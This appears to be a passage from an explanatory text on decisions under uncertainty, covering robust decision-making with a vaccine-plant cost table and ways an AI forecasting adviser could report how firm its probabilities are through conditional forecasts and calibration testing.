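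Both sides have a good point, and the table suggests a way to combine them. An adviser who is asked for the chances of 1 million, 10 million and 100 million deaths has to show how quickly she thinks the chance falls as the death toll rises. But testers could check only the forecast for 1 million deaths within a reasonable time, and the forecasts for larger pandemics affect the expected number of deaths most.

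### Deciding without a number

Johnson and colleagues list rules of thumb, such as avoiding the worst case, for situations in which nobody can assign probabilities. Planners also use *robust decision-making*, a method that RAND researchers developed. They test each plan in many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably well in most of them, rather than the best plan for one forecast. They also work out what would make the chosen plan fail.

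For example, suppose a health ministry must decide how much capacity to build for making vaccines. The table gives the total cost of each plan, including the harm from disease, for three possible futures:

| Plan | No pandemic | Severe pandemic | Extreme pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 0 | 60 | 200 |
| Build a large plant | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Build a small plant that can expand | 12 | 35 | 60 |

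Under a worst-case rule, the ministry would build the large plant, because it never costs more than 40. The small plant keeps the ministry's options open. Whatever happens, another plan would have been cheaper than the small plant, but by at most 20. The large plant can cost 30 more than the cheapest plan, and building nothing can cost 160 more.

The ministry can also check whether the missing probability matters. Suppose experts put the chance of no pandemic anywhere from 45 to 85 percent and consider the severe and extreme kinds equally likely. The small plant has the lowest expected cost across that range, so the ministry can build it without settling the experts' dispute. If the range extended to 95 percent, building nothing would have a lower expected cost at the top, and the ministry would have a reason to pay for better forecasts.

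None of these methods avoids judgment about what is plausible. If someone adds a future in which an accident at the large plant starts a pandemic that costs 500, the worst-case rule counts against the large plant, however unlikely the accident is. The table also leaves out anything the ministry has not thought of, such as a disease for which no vaccine works. Unspent money would help in that case, which is another reason to prefer plans the ministry can change.

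### Reporting how firm a forecast is

An AI adviser could give a single probability for scoring and separately tell the client how firm that probability is. Murphy's forecasting agent already has what it would need to do this, because along with its probability and summary of the evidence, it records a confidence level and a list of open questions, which it uses to decide what to search for next. But it submits only the probability, so the rest has no direct effect on its score.

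The range of forecasts from several runs of a system is a doubtful measure of its uncertainty, because the runs may differ only in which articles they found, or agree because they share a mistake. Murphy also tested pulling the combined forecast toward 50 percent when the runs disagreed more. On the ForecastBench questions used for tuning, the best setting was no pull. Using disagreement this way therefore did not improve the point forecast, though a client might still want to know about it.

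A more testable way to report firmness is to say how far particular news would change the probability. Suppose two advisers both see a 20 percent chance of a North Korean missile launch and a one in six chance that satellite images will show fuel trucks at the launch site.

| | Forecast now | If the images show fuel trucks | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser with a soft forecast | 20% | 45% | 15% |
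| Adviser with a firm forecast | 20% | 22% | 19.6% |

The official learns from the soft forecast that it may be worth waiting for the images. A tester can score these conditional forecasts with an ordinary proper score once the images arrive and the deadline passes. Over many questions, an adviser whose forecasts are too firm or too soft will score worse, just as Ben would predict later tosses badly if he acted as though he had already tossed his coin 1,000 times.

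This measures how a forecast should respond to evidence the adviser has thought of. The adviser can also set aside some probability for "something else" to cover outcomes it has not thought of, and a tester can check how often such outcomes occur. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues' language model chose "none of the above" too rarely, even on quiz questions. Newer models therefore need testing for the same fault before anyone relies on their lists of what could go wrong.
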